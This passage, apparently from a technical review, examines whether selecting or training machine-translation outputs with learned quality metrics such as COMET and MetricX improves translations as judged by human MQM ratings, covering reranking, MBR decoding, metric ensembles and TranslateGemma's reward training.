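In principle, either a better pool of candidates or a better metric could make reranking work, and the outlier argument doesn't establish which would help more. In the invented example, reducing the number of unrelated candidates from 100 to 2 lowers the risk of choosing one from 63% to 2%. Keeping all 100 but using a metric that makes a tenth as many mistakes lowers the risk to about 10%.

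Unfiltered sampling cannot fully explain COMET-QE's losses, because it also lost with the strictly filtered pools. Unrelated sentences were probably rare in those pools, so the metric must also have overrated translations with errors of a more ordinary kind. Filtering may still have reduced the loss, but the two studies used different human rating scales, so their losses are not comparable.

Reliance on a single score is a more plausible explanation. For Russian, the tuned mixture scored almost 10 points higher than COMET-QE alone, turning a loss into a gain. But the other metrics in the mixture may have been better than COMET-QE, and the tuning could give a poor metric little weight. Separating the benefit of combining metrics from the benefit of adding better ones would require expert ratings of the translations each metric chooses on its own.

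Reranking succeeded in a later experiment that used a single metric and a looser filter. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 1,024 translations per sentence from the Qwen2.5 language models and kept the one with the highest score from CometKiwi-22, a newer QE metric. They used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which admits many words that a threshold of 0.6 would remove. Four bilingual annotators used ESA to score the English–Japanese output from 0 to 100.

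| Model size (parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Reranking raised the ratings for every model size, but the baseline was a random sample, not beam search. Part of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding unlucky samples, which greedy decoding or beam search might also have achieved. The test covered only 50 segments per model size, and the 7-billion-parameter model's single samples scored slightly below those of the smallest model. Small differences therefore mean little, including the largest model's one-point lead over the human reference, which scored 73.5.

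Even so, the ratings did not fall here, so neither a large, loosely filtered pool nor a single QE score is enough on its own to ruin the output. The metric was newer than COMET-QE, but the translation models were also different. Large language models probably produce few sentences unrelated to the source when they translate into a language they handle well, which would make the metric's task easier.

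The English–Icelandic results in the same paper show how much still depends on the translation model. The Qwen models often mixed other languages, such as Chinese, into their Icelandic. As the pools grew, scores on every neural metric rose steadily, while BLEU and chrF++ fell for all but the largest model. No human ratings exist for these translations, but Tan and colleagues found that the neural metrics failed to detect severe language mixing. In one example, the candidate selected from a pool of four was still nonsense, and CometKiwi gave it 0.311, barely more than the 0.298 it gave a single sample. Because reranking uses only the order of the scores, it returns the top-scoring candidate even when the whole pool is bad, unless the developer sets a minimum score.

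Work on later metrics provides more direct evidence of a specific weakness in the earlier ones. The documentation of Google's *MetricX-23* lists "fluent but unrelated translation" among the problems that learned metrics commonly miss. To train the metric to catch it, the developers paired source sentences with human translations of other sentences of similar length and gave these pairs the worst possible score. They also included these examples when training the QE versions. In the final stage of training, on MQM ratings, each set of artificial examples made up only about 0.05% of the data. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested such examples in the next version, MetricX-24, and found that adding them largely fixed the problem in the variants that use a reference.

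The metric is therefore the most likely main cause of the early failures, and the unfiltered pool made its mistakes more frequent. Both QE metrics had won their competitions on the output of ordinary translation systems, so developers had little reason to train them to detect fluent translations of some other sentence. A small amount of training data can fix this weakness, but developers have to anticipate the error and include examples of it. The Icelandic results suggest that CometKiwi had not learned to recognize mixed languages.

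Larger pools make such mistakes more likely, often for little benefit. *When is more search useful?* measured how quickly sentences benefit from additional candidates, using CometKiwi-22 for reranking and COMET-22 for evaluation against human references. With a translation model of 2 billion parameters, about 60% of the sentences reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates. For those sentences, the other 896 candidates in the full pool could add little quality even as measured by COMET, but any of them could still be a bad translation that the QE metric overrates.

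## Why did single-metric selection stop helping with a large language model?

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had professionals use MQM to rate translations selected with a single modern metric. These translations generally did not beat greedy decoding, even though both the candidate pools and the metrics had improved since the early reranking failures. The finding went against MetricX, which Deutsch and Freitag had helped to develop.

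The translations came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a large language model that Google released in December 2023. Each prompt included five example translations, all with a perfect score from MetricX-QE, the version of MetricX that needs no reference translation. For every source segment in 14 language pairs, the team drew 128 samples with epsilon sampling, which excludes words whose probability falls below a small threshold. For each of 17 metrics, they then chose one sample by MBR decoding or QE reranking.

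Raters judged six of the pairs, with 400 source segments in each. The German and Chinese texts came from the 2023 WMT competition, and raters saw them in context. The Swahili, Hausa, Hindi and Malayalam segments came from FLORES-200, a multilingual test set, and raters saw each one in isolation. A single rater judged all the translations of a given segment.

### No single metric reliably beat greedy decoding

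The table gives the MQM error scores, where lower is better. XCOMET-XXL and COMET22 are versions of COMET that use a reference, and CometKiwi23-XXL is a version that does not. AfriCOMET and IndicCOMET are adaptations of COMET for African and Indian languages. All translations are from English except those in the Chinese–English column. A dagger marks scores significantly worse than those of greedy decoding.

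| Selected by | German | Chinese–English | Swahili | Hausa | Hindi | Malayalam | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.74 | 1.52 |
| MetricX | 2.38 | 3.15† | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 1.59 |
| MetricX-QE | 2.32 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 2.60† | 1.77† |
| XCOMET-XXL | 2.74 | 3.04† | – | – | – | – | – |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 2.96† | 2.98 | – | – | – | – | – |
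| COMET22 | 2.07 | 2.65 | – | – | – | – | – |
| AfriCOMET | – | – | 0.97 | 1.17 | – | – | – |
| AfriCOMET-QE | – | – | 1.44† | 1.29 | – | – | – |
| IndicCOMET | – | – | – | – | 0.93 | 2.29† | – |

The six language pairs provide 24 comparisons between a single metric's choices and greedy decoding. Raters found more errors in the metric's choices in 18 comparisons and fewer in six. Six of the 18 losses were significant, but none of the gains were. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests at the 0.05 level, equally likely to be a gain or a loss.

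On average over all 14 test pairs, MetricX decoding cut the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.656. On the six rated pairs alone, that score fell from 1.52 to 0.58, but the raters' overall error score rose from 1.52 to 1.59. MetricX imitates the 0-to-25 scale of MQM, so the two changes are roughly comparable. After MetricX decoding, the metric's score was about one point per segment lower than the raters', a difference equivalent to one minor error in every sentence.

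### Six losses that other metrics scored as gains

A common precaution is to select translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. According to Kovacs and colleagues, earlier work had assumed that this avoids the bias, but nobody had tested it. Their averages over the 14 pairs seem reassuring at first, because MetricX decoding also improved the scores of six other learned metrics. XCOMET-XXL, for example, rose from 82.3 to 85.5 and CometKiwi23-XXL from 76.8 to 79.0. Only COMET22 and BLEURT fell, by less than one point each.

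The next table lists the six significant losses, with the greedy decoding score first and the score for the metric's choices second. The paper's text mentions the first four, and its results table also marks the other two. Lower is better for rater and MetricX scores, and higher is better for XCOMET-XXL and COMET22 scores.

| Selected by | Language pair | Raters (MQM) | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 |
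|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | Chinese–English | 2.56 → 3.15 | 2.19 → 1.01 | 90.9 → 93.9 | 82.7 → 82.1 |
| MetricX-QE | English–Malayalam | 1.74 → 2.60 | 0.85 → 0.57 | 91.7 → 93.3 | 88.5 → 87.7 |
| AfriCOMET-QE | English–Swahili | 1.03 → 1.44 | 1.70 → 1.42 | 83.7 → 85.1 | 86.0 → 85.8 |
| IndicCOMET | English–Malayalam | 1.74 → 2.29 | 0.85 → 0.74 | 91.7 → 92.3 | 88.5 → 89.5 |
| XCOMET-XXL | Chinese–English | 2.56 → 3.04 | 2.19 → 1.41 | 90.9 → 96.2 | 82.7 → 81.8 |
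| CometKiwi23-XXL | English–German | 2.22 → 2.96 | 1.24 → 1.06 | 90.1 → 92.0 | 85.6 → 85.1 |

A developer who checked any of these outputs with MetricX or XCOMET-XXL would have seen an improvement. Of all 24 comparisons, 18 used a metric other than MetricX for selection. The MetricX score improved in all 18, but the raters found fewer errors in only four. The XCOMET-XXL score improved in 21 of the 22 comparisons that used a different metric for selection, and the raters found fewer errors in six of those 21.

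As a check, COMET22 did no better than always predicting a loss. Each agreed with the direction of the raters' judgments in 16 of 21 comparisons, leaving out COMET22's own selections and one tie. COMET22 fell in five of the six cases in the table, but it rose for the IndicCOMET translations into Malayalam, which the raters judged clearly worse.

### Why a second learned metric repeats the error

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, point out that checking with a second metric works only if the two metrics do not make the same mistakes. They doubt this holds in machine translation, because most learned metrics have similar architectures and training data.

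A simple model shows how shared mistakes get through the check. Let $q$ be the real quality of a translation, $s$ an error that metrics A and B both make, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ the errors that each makes alone:

$$m_A = q + s + e_A, \qquad m_B = q + s + e_B$$

Suppose A selects translations that it scores, on average, 4 points above the average sample. One point comes from real quality, one from the shared error and two from A's own error. B's own error did not affect the selection, so it averages out over many sentences, and B scores the same translations only 2 points above the average sample. B's estimate is less biased than A's, but it is still twice the real gain.

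The baseline adds to the problem because greedy output is usually better than an average sample. If it is 1.2 points better and both metrics score it accurately, A shows a gain of 2.8 points over greedy decoding and B a gain of 0.8, while the real change is a loss of 0.2. In this invented example, both metrics show an improvement where an expert would find a slight decline, as happened with many of the Gemini translations.

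The scores from Kovacs and colleagues fit this explanation. Greedy decoding averaged 82.3 on XCOMET-XXL, and translations selected with other metrics generally scored higher the closer those metrics were to XCOMET-XXL: 86.6 for CometKiwi23-XXL, 85.5 for MetricX, 83.8 for BLEURT and 82.6 for chrF. But human raters scored the translations selected with CometKiwi23-XXL worse than greedy decoding in both language pairs they rated.

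Pombal and colleagues looked for the same distortion in single segments. They compared two ways to improve English-to-Chinese translation with Tower-v2, a language model for translation. One was to replace the 7-billion-parameter model with the 70-billion-parameter one, and the other was to add MBR decoding with COMET to the smaller model. With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of segments. With MBR decoding, this fell to about 63%, and for about a third of segments COMET rose while chrF fell. Even segments with no change in chrF gained COMET points. MBR decoding with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less strongly. They found a similar distortion when they replaced chrF with human scores from the 2024 WMT competition, which used ESA instead of MQM.

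They also used those human scores to test whether switching metrics helps. One competing system had used MBR decoding with COMET, and they measured how well each metric reproduced the human comparisons between that system and the others. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares the metric's confidence that one system is better with the humans' confidence, where 1 is perfect agreement. COMET reached 0.828, MetricX and CometKiwi 0.822, and XCOMET 0.820. Evaluating with one of the other learned metrics was therefore no better than evaluating with COMET, which had been used to select the translations.

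Lexical metrics do not solve the problem, because they underrate optimized translations instead of overrating them. In the 2021 study of MBR decoding with BLEURT, BLEU fell sharply for translations that experts preferred. In the test by Pombal and colleagues, chrF reached an accuracy of only 0.596.

The same paper proposes a correction called MintAdjust, a regression model that predicts a translation's COMET score from its scores on several other metrics. The model is trained only on translations that were not selected with a metric. For optimized translations, the predicted score then replaces the actual COMET score. If COMET has risen much more than the other metrics would normally imply, this removes some of the excess. Accuracy stayed at 0.828 over all system pairs and rose from 0.678 to 0.685 for comparisons with the strongest systems. A variant that used only reference-based metrics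 and was trained on all the other systems reached 0.866. However, it was the best of many variants tried on the same test data, so its advantage may be partly luck. The correction also cannot remove an error that all the input metrics share.

### Averaging ranks over several metrics

If metrics have partly different faults, combining them during selection should help more than changing the metric afterwards. Kovacs and colleagues combined them by rank, which avoids putting their scores on a common scale. Each metric ranks the 128 samples from 0 (best) to 127 (worst). A reference-based metric ranks them by their average score against the other samples, as in MBR decoding, and a QE metric ranks them by its direct score. The method then averages each sample's ranks and returns the sample with the lowest average.

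This example uses four invented candidate translations of the German sentence about the board that postponed its decision to June. Candidate C, "The board will meet in June", is fluent but wrong, and the other three are sound. Metric 1 counts errors, so lower scores are better, while higher scores are better on the other two metrics. Ranks are in brackets.

| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Mean rank |
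|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 (3) | 84 (2) | 61 (0) | 1.67 |
| B | 0.9 (1) | 88 (0) | 58 (1) | 0.67 |
| C | 0.3 (0) | 71 (3) | 30 (3) | 2.00 |
| D | 1.0 (2) | 86 (1) | 55 (2) | 1.67 |

Metric 1 alone would select C. Averaging the ranks selects B, which every metric ranks first or second. Ranks ignore the size of a difference, so the large lead that metric 1 wrongly gives C counts no more than a small one would. But if the only other metric were closely related to metric 1 and also ranked C first, C would have a mean rank of 0 and win.

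The raters judged four ensembles in all six language pairs. Two averaged the ranks from several metrics, including MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET22, BLEURT and YiSi, plus the African and Indian metrics where these applied. One of these also included BLEU, chrF and other lexical metrics. The other two ensembles kept the 32 samples with the best QE scores and then applied MBR decoding to those, which reduces the pairwise comparisons for each metric from 16,384 to 1,024.

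| Method | Overall MQM score | Language pairs with fewer errors than greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | – |
| Varied metrics, including lexical ones | 1.27 | 6 of 6 |
| Varied metrics, no lexical ones | 1.28 | 6 of 6 |
| QE filter, then varied metrics | 1.27 | 6 of 6 |
| MetricX-QE filter, then MetricX | 1.53 | 4 of 6 |

The three varied ensembles all beat greedy decoding at the 0.001 significance level. The improvement of 0.25 points equals one fewer major error in every 20 segments. It was tiny in some language pairs, such as Chinese into English (0.01 to 0.07 points), and most differences within a single pair were not significant.

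The two-step ensembles are the most useful comparison because both first filtered translations with MetricX-QE (the varied version also used AfriCOMET-QE for the African languages). Using MetricX in the second step did no better than greedy decoding, while using varied metrics lowered the error score to 1.27. Adding a second metric from the same family is therefore not enough. Kovacs and colleagues likewise attribute their result to different metrics favoring different bad translations.

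The ensembles may also have worked because they changed the wording less. For English–German, MetricX decoding lowered BLEU against the human reference from 45.4 to 27.4, while the ensemble with lexical metrics lowered it only to 42.2. COMET22, the only single metric that did better than greedy decoding in this language pair, lowered it to 39.7. But smaller wording changes do not fully explain the results, because the ensemble with the best German MQM score, 1.69, had a BLEU score of 36.3, lower than COMET22's.

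Combining metrics reduced the bias but did not remove it. On the six rated pairs, the ensemble with lexical metrics scored 0.51 MetricX points better than greedy decoding, about twice the improvement that the raters found. Averaging ranks can cancel errors specific to individual metrics, but not errors that all the metrics share.

### Why did the earlier gains disappear?

In earlier studies by Freitag and colleagues, experts preferred MBR translations selected with BLEURT alone. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that their results differ mainly because their baseline was stronger. Gemini's greedy output received a better overall score than the human references, so there were fewer errors to remove, and the harm from metric bias could outweigh the benefit of selection. They suspect that past gains came mostly from fluency and style, which modern language models already handle well, while accuracy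 tended to suffer under single-metric selection.

This explanation is plausible, but the baseline still left room for improvement. The varied ensembles found better translations in the same pools of 128 samples, so the single metrics must have failed to pick them out. Selection also did not do the most harm where greedy decoding was best. MetricX decoding had its worst result from Chinese into English, where greedy decoding had its highest error score, and its best result into Hindi, where greedy decoding had its lowest. This comparison is a weak test because the raters and texts differed, but it does not support the explanation.

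Unfamiliar text is unlikely to be the main reason single-metric selection stopped helping. The WMT material included speech transcripts, user reviews and posts from the social network Mastodon, which were rare in the metrics' training data and could have made their scores less reliable. But when Kovacs and colleagues split the ratings by type of text, they found no clear effect. For translations into German, MetricX decoding raised the error score on news from 1.95 to 3.47 but lowered it on Mastodon posts from 1.29 to 1.17, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliar text were the problem. The subsets are small, however.

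Another suggested explanation is that MetricX compares candidates only with other samples, not the source, so a translation can be selected despite a mistake if many samples share it. This may have contributed, but it cannot explain the losses with MetricX-QE, AfriCOMET-QE and CometKiwi23-XXL, which score translations against the source.

The change of metric is harder to rule out. BLEURT produced the clearest earlier gains, but the raters in this study saw no translations selected with it. Kovacs and colleagues estimated how other metrics would have done by correlating their scores with the raters' scores on the rated translations. They concluded that no other metric was likely to do significantly better, but their figures leave this uncertain for BLEURT. When BLEURT scored translations against the other samples, as in MBR decoding, its scores correlated with the raters' more strongly than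 MetricX's did in three language pairs and less strongly in the other three. For English–German the correlations were 0.134 for BLEURT and 0.089 for MetricX. All of these correlations come from translations that some method had already selected, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the pool.

### One rater per segment, one translation model

Only one rater scored each segment, so personal preferences and oversights do not average out within a segment, even though the same rater scored every method's translation of it. The significance tests were paired t-tests across segments, which may overstate the certainty for the WMT texts because several segments can come from one document. With 400 segments per language pair, the results for individual languages are also imprecise.

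The overall scores are more informative. MetricX-QE's loss of 0.25 points was significant at the 0.01 level but not at the 0.001 level, which implies a standard error between about 0.08 and 0.10. If the uncertainty was similar for MetricX decoding, its measured loss of 0.07 points is compatible with anything from a gain of about 0.1 to a loss of about 0.25. MetricX decoding could therefore have helped slightly, but not by anything close to the 0.93-point improvement in the MetricX score.

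Kovacs and colleagues produced all the translations with one model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, using one style of prompt and one sampling method, and translated each segment separately. They note that other choices could change the results. The model is also old now. If single-metric selection failed because the model's baseline was already strong, the method should help even less with today's better models, unless metrics have improved at the same pace in distinguishing between good translations.

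## Did gains survive when the metric was used in training?

MBR decoding and QE reranking use the metric every time the system translates a sentence, while metric-reward training uses it only during training. The trained model then translates with beam search or greedy decoding, which takes the usual amount of compute.

Training could also change which of the metric's mistakes appear in the translations. In selection, a single misjudged candidate can result in a bad translation. A model trained on 200,000 selected translations is less affected by isolated errors, because a wrong date in one sentence and a missing clause in another don't form a pattern it could learn. But it can learn any fault that the metric consistently misses or rewards, and then repeat it throughout its translations. We therefore expect training to help when the metric's mistakes are scattered and to do harm when they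 are systematic.

An early attempt was discouraging: in 2016, Google trained its neural translation system to earn higher BLEU scores, and human raters found no improvement.

### Imitating translations that a metric selected

*MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar et al., 2023) tested a simple way to train with learned metrics. A "teacher" model translates each source sentence 256 times, using epsilon sampling. A metric then selects one of the translations, either by QE reranking with a version of MetricX or by MBR decoding with BLEURT. A "student" model trains on the selected translations and then translates with beam search. The teacher can be an earlier copy of the student or a stronger model. The method needs no human translations, so the team could use 200,000 English sentences from the web.

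The student was an English–German model with 375 million parameters. Its strongest versions were trained first on about 30,000 human translations from old WMT test sets and then on the metric-selected translations. The stronger teacher was PaLM-2 Bison, a Google language model that the team had tuned on the same human translations. Nine professional translators used MQM to rate five systems on the WMT 2022 test set. COMET20, the 2020 version of COMET, was not used to select the training translations.

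| System | MQM (lower is better) | COMET20 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 1.422 | 57.79 |
| Base model, QE reranking | 1.289 | 59.21 |
| Tuned on human translations | 1.183 | 60.95 |
| Then tuned on its own QE-selected output | 1.099 | 61.11 |
| Or then tuned on PaLM-2's QE-selected output | 1.085 | 62.35 |

The best system had an error score 24% lower than beam search with the base model, but most of this improvement came from the human translations, which lowered the score by 0.239. The metric-selected translations lowered it by a further 0.084 or 0.098. Over 1,000 segments, 0.084 points per segment equals about 17 major errors. The main results include significance tests for COMET20 but not for MQM. On COMET20, the improvement from PaLM-2's translations was significant, but the improvement from the student's own translations was not. Differences of less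 than 0.1 may just be noise in the ratings, a risk that Riley and colleagues think grows as systems improve.

COMET20, which was not used in the optimization, ranked the five systems in the same order as the raters did, but it was less reliable about the size of the differences. Replacing the student's own translations with PaLM-2's raised COMET20 by 1.24 points, almost as much as QE reranking had raised it over beam search. The raters found a difference of 0.133 for reranking but only 0.014 for the switch to PaLM-2's translations.

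The raters did not evaluate the control systems, so only COMET20 indicates how much the selection itself contributed. Tuning the student on its own beam search output instead lowered COMET20 from 60.95 to 60.06, so more training on the model's own translations does not help by itself. Tuning on PaLM-2's greedy translations, which no metric had selected, raised the score from 60.95 to 61.61, nearly half the gain from PaLM-2's QE-selected translations. Much of the benefit of a strong teacher therefore comes from its being a better translator.

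COMET20 scores also give some support to the idea that training filters out scattered mistakes. QE reranking with the base model scored 59.21. A student trained from the same base model on QE-selected translations of the web sentences scored 60.49 with beam search, higher than the method it was trained to imitate. The additional text may have helped too, and no expert rated this student's translations.

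A student model trained on PaLM-2 translations selected by MBR decoding with BLEURT had the highest COMET20 score, 63.62, compared with 63.26 for the best WMT 2022 entry. But BLEURT and COMET20 were trained on the same human judgments and may share faults, so this result is doubtful without expert ratings.

### Asking the model for a high score

Researchers can also use a metric to label training data rather than select it. In *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023), Tomani, Vilar and colleagues scored all 296 million English–German sentence pairs in their training data with MetricX-QE. They split the pairs by score into ten equal groups and labeled each pair with its group number, from 0 to 9. They used the labels in two ways.

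In quality prompting, the label follows the source sentence during training, so the model learns what translations at each quality level look like. To translate a new sentence, the developer adds the highest label and decodes once, as usual. In quality prediction, the label follows the translation, so the model learns to grade its own translations. When translating, it produces 1,024 samples with a grade for each, and the system returns the one with the best grade, breaking ties by the model's confidence in the grade.

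Professional translators used MQM to rate a 551-million-parameter model's translations of the WMT 2022 test set. An asterisk marks significant differences from ordinary decoding. The paper did not test MetricX differences for significance because its methods optimized that metric.

| Method | MetricX (higher is better) | COMET22 (higher is better) | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 80.2 | 85.8 | 1.81 |
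| Quality prompting | 82.3 | 87.1* | 1.43* |
| Quality prediction | 82.0 | 86.5* | 2.07 |
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 83.3 | 86.9* | 1.50* |
| MBR with BLEURT, 50 samples | 82.5 | 86.8* | 1.41* |
| Quality prediction, then MBR | 83.4 | 87.5* | 1.45* |

Quality prompting lowered the error score by 21%, slightly more than reranking 1,024 samples with the full metric, and it needed only one translation per sentence. This is the clearest expert-confirmed gain from using a learned metric in training. However, the metric influenced training only mildly. The model still learned from existing translations, with labels that only showed which ones MetricX-QE scored higher. Training did not push the model to search for new outputs that the metric would overrate.

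Quality prediction raised both automatic scores, but the raters found 14% more error points than with ordinary decoding. This loss was not marked as significant, but the significant COMET22 gain did not appear in the ratings. COMET22 ranked the three methods that do not use MBR decoding in the same order as the raters, but wrongly scored all three above ordinary decoding, as we would expect if it overrates optimized output in general.

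The failure resembles the early failures of QE reranking. The model's grades were a poor copy of the metric. On single segments from another test set, they correlated with human judgments at 0.41, compared with 0.63 for MetricX-QE. When the team used the same grades only to shortlist 50 candidates and chose among them with MBR decoding, the error score dropped to 1.45. So the model could produce good translations, but its grades could not reliably identify the best one.

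It is also uncertain how much of the prompting gain depends on labels. A model trained with ordinary methods on only the half of the data with the better MetricX-QE scores reached a COMET22 score of 87.0, compared with 87.1 for prompting. Discarding bad training data might therefore have achieved most of the improvement, but raters did not evaluate that model.

The two studies also help explain why selection with a single metric stopped working for Kovacs and colleagues. In them, experts preferred both methods to ordinary decoding, QE reranking twice and MBR decoding with BLEURT once. MetricX-QE belongs to the same family as the metric that brought no gain when used to select among Gemini's English–German translations, so the stronger translation model is a more likely reason for the change than a worse metric.

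### TranslateGemma's two stages of training

Reinforcement learning optimizes more strongly for a metric, because the model keeps producing new translations and adjusting to their scores. An MQM evaluation of TranslateGemma tested this approach in ten language pairs. Google released the open TranslateGemma translation models in January 2026, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. It built them by further training Gemma 3, its family of general-purpose language models.

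MetricX influenced the training even before reinforcement learning began. In the first stage, the models imitated translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger Google model. Gemini produced 128 samples for each source text, and the developers used MetricX-24-QE to choose among them. They also used it to help choose the source texts. Gemini translated each candidate text twice, once with greedy decoding and once by sampling, and the developers kept the texts where the sample's MetricX score improved most on the greedy translation's. This favors texts where selection can help most, but it may also favor texts where the metric most overrates the sample. The models also trained on human translations for less common languages and on general instructions unrelated to translation.

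In the second stage, the models were trained with rewards for their own translations. The reward combined MetricX, AutoMQM, chrF and a penalty for unnatural phrasing with a general reward model for skills such as reasoning and following instructions. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, the AutoMQM model was trained on WMT's expert annotations from 2020 to 2023. To identify unnatural phrasing, the language model being trained was itself prompted to mark phrases that a native speaker would not use. Only chrF used reference translations, which came from Gemini.

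MetricX and chrF give one score to a whole translation. AutoMQM and the naturalness judge mark particular stretches of text, so the developers could assign their penalties to individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a simplified example, a model translates the sentence about the board as "The board postponed the decision to July", although the source says June. MetricX gives it an error score of 3. The developers subtract this from 5, so every word receives a reward of 2. AutoMQM marks "July" as a major error, with a penalty of 5. The combined reward is then

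$$r_{\text{July}} = 2 - 5 = -3, \qquad r_{\text{other words}} = 2.$$

After the rewards are put on a common scale across the batch, training makes "July" less likely in this context without penalizing the rest of the sentence. With a sentence-level reward alone, training would need many examples to isolate the word that lowered the score.

### Better in seven of ten language pairs

Professional translators used MQM to rate translations by TranslateGemma 12B and 27B (12 and 27 billion parameters) and by Gemma 3 27B. The texts were news, literature and social media posts from the WMT 2025 test set, each cut to at most 12 sentences. The same rater judged all three translations of a document. The table shows these ratings and the MetricX scores, which come from a different test set, WMT24++, and cover only translations from English. Lower is better for both, and "TG" stands for TranslateGemma.

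| Language pair | MQM: Gemma 3 27B | MQM: TG 27B | MQM: TG 12B | MetricX: Gemma 3 27B | MetricX: TG 27B | MetricX: TG 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.60 | 1.88 | 2.17 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.63 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.11 | 3.17 | 3.47 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.43 | 2.81 | 2.97 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.92 | 4.45 | 5.36 |
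| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 2.47 | 1.86 | 2.07 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.68 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 | – | – | – |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 | – | – | – |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 | – | – | – |

The 27B model had 0.7 to 1.7 fewer error points per segment than Gemma 3 in seven language pairs. The two scored about the same in the two pairs into German, and the 27B model did worse from Japanese into English because it mistranslated names. The technical report gives no significance tests, but seven gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are much larger than the differences in the study by Finkelstein and colleagues.

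For this model, the improvements measured by MetricX and by human raters were also fairly close on average. Over the seven pairs from English, the average MetricX error fell by 24% and the average MQM score by 19%. The exception was German, where MetricX showed a 27% improvement but the raters found none. Gemma 3 already had its best MQM score in German, which fits the idea that strong baselines leave little to correct. Italian does not fit it, because the raters found a 28% improvement over a baseline that was almost as good.

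TranslateGemma's reward mixes a lexical metric with several learned ones, and this variety may have helped keep the gap small. In the experiments by Kovacs and colleagues, varied metrics offset some of each other's errors. But this explanation is a guess for TranslateGemma, because Google did not release a version trained on MetricX alone for raters to compare.

### Metrics favored the 12B model, raters the larger Gemma

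Averaged over all 55 language pairs in WMT24++, the 12B TranslateGemma scored better than the 27B Gemma 3 on both MetricX (3.60 against 4.04, where lower is better) and COMET22 (83.5 against 83.1, where higher is better). The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* presents this as an efficiency gain, since a developer could get better translations from a model less than half the size.

The raters disagreed with MetricX. They scored the 12B model worse than Gemma 3 in seven of the ten pairs, the same in Swahili, slightly better in Marathi and clearly better only in Italian. Over the seven pairs from English, its MetricX error was 16% lower than Gemma's, but its MQM error score was 21% higher. Without Serbian, which accounts for much of this increase, the MQM score was still about 9% higher. The technical report calls the 12B model competitive with the larger Gemma, especially in widely used languages,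 but the 12B model's MQM score in German was 45% higher.

The contrast is most striking for Serbian, where MetricX scored the 12B model's translations slightly better than the 27B model's, but the raters gave the 12B model's translations nearly twice as many error points.

The ratings contradict the claim that training made up for the difference in size. They don't show that training made the 12B model worse, because the raters did not rate the 12B version of Gemma 3. TranslateGemma may well have improved on that version and still fallen short of a model more than twice as large.

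Metric bias is one likely reason for the contradiction. MetricX was used to help choose the training data and then as part of the reward, so its scores for TranslateGemma are not an independent check. COMET22 was not part of the reward, but studies of selection have shown that a related metric can share the bias. Training might teach a small model the qualities that raise metric scores without giving it a larger model's knowledge.

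The test sets may also be responsible. The raters judged different texts from those the metrics scored, and the WMT 2025 texts may have been harder in ways that favor large models. MetricX scores for the rated translations would help separate the two explanations, but the technical report does not include them.

The ratings also can't isolate what reinforcement learning contributed, because raters saw no translations from a TranslateGemma model that had stopped after the first stage. Learning from Gemini's translations could have produced much of the gain alone, as training on PaLM-2's greedy translations did for COMET20 scores in the earlier study.

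### Reinforcement learning against ordinary tuning

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison, although without MQM, in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. They started with NLLB, an open translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, and tuned it on existing English–German translations. They then trained it further with xCOMET as the reward, either as one score per sentence or as separate rewards for each token. In another version, they used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of translations to favor the one with the higher xCOMET score. Two professional translators scored 200 segments from 0 to 100, without marking errors. Higher is better in every column.

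| Training | xCOMET | COMET22 | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 94.97 | 87.18 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| Preference tuning | 95.31 | 87.02 | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, sentence reward | 95.55 | 87.18 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, token reward | 96.18 | 88.27 | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human translation | – | – | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Both raters scored the two reinforcement-learning versions about two to three points higher than ordinary tuning. Their agreement makes a real gain plausible, but 200 segments is a small sample for detecting differences of this size. Preference tuning raised the xCOMET score, yet both raters scored its translations below those of ordinary tuning, one of them by five points. Using a metric in training therefore does not guarantee better translations, even when the same metric leads to better ones under another training method.

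The metrics also exaggerated the advantage of token-level rewards. COMET22 scored the token version 1.09 points higher than the sentence version, while one rater scored the two almost the same and the other preferred the sentence version. In a second test, with a larger model and texts of up to about 1,000 characters, human raters did prefer token-level rewards, by 2.3 points on average and by more on longer texts. This makes sense, because a single score for a long passage gives little information about where the errors are.

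### Rewards that a model can exploit

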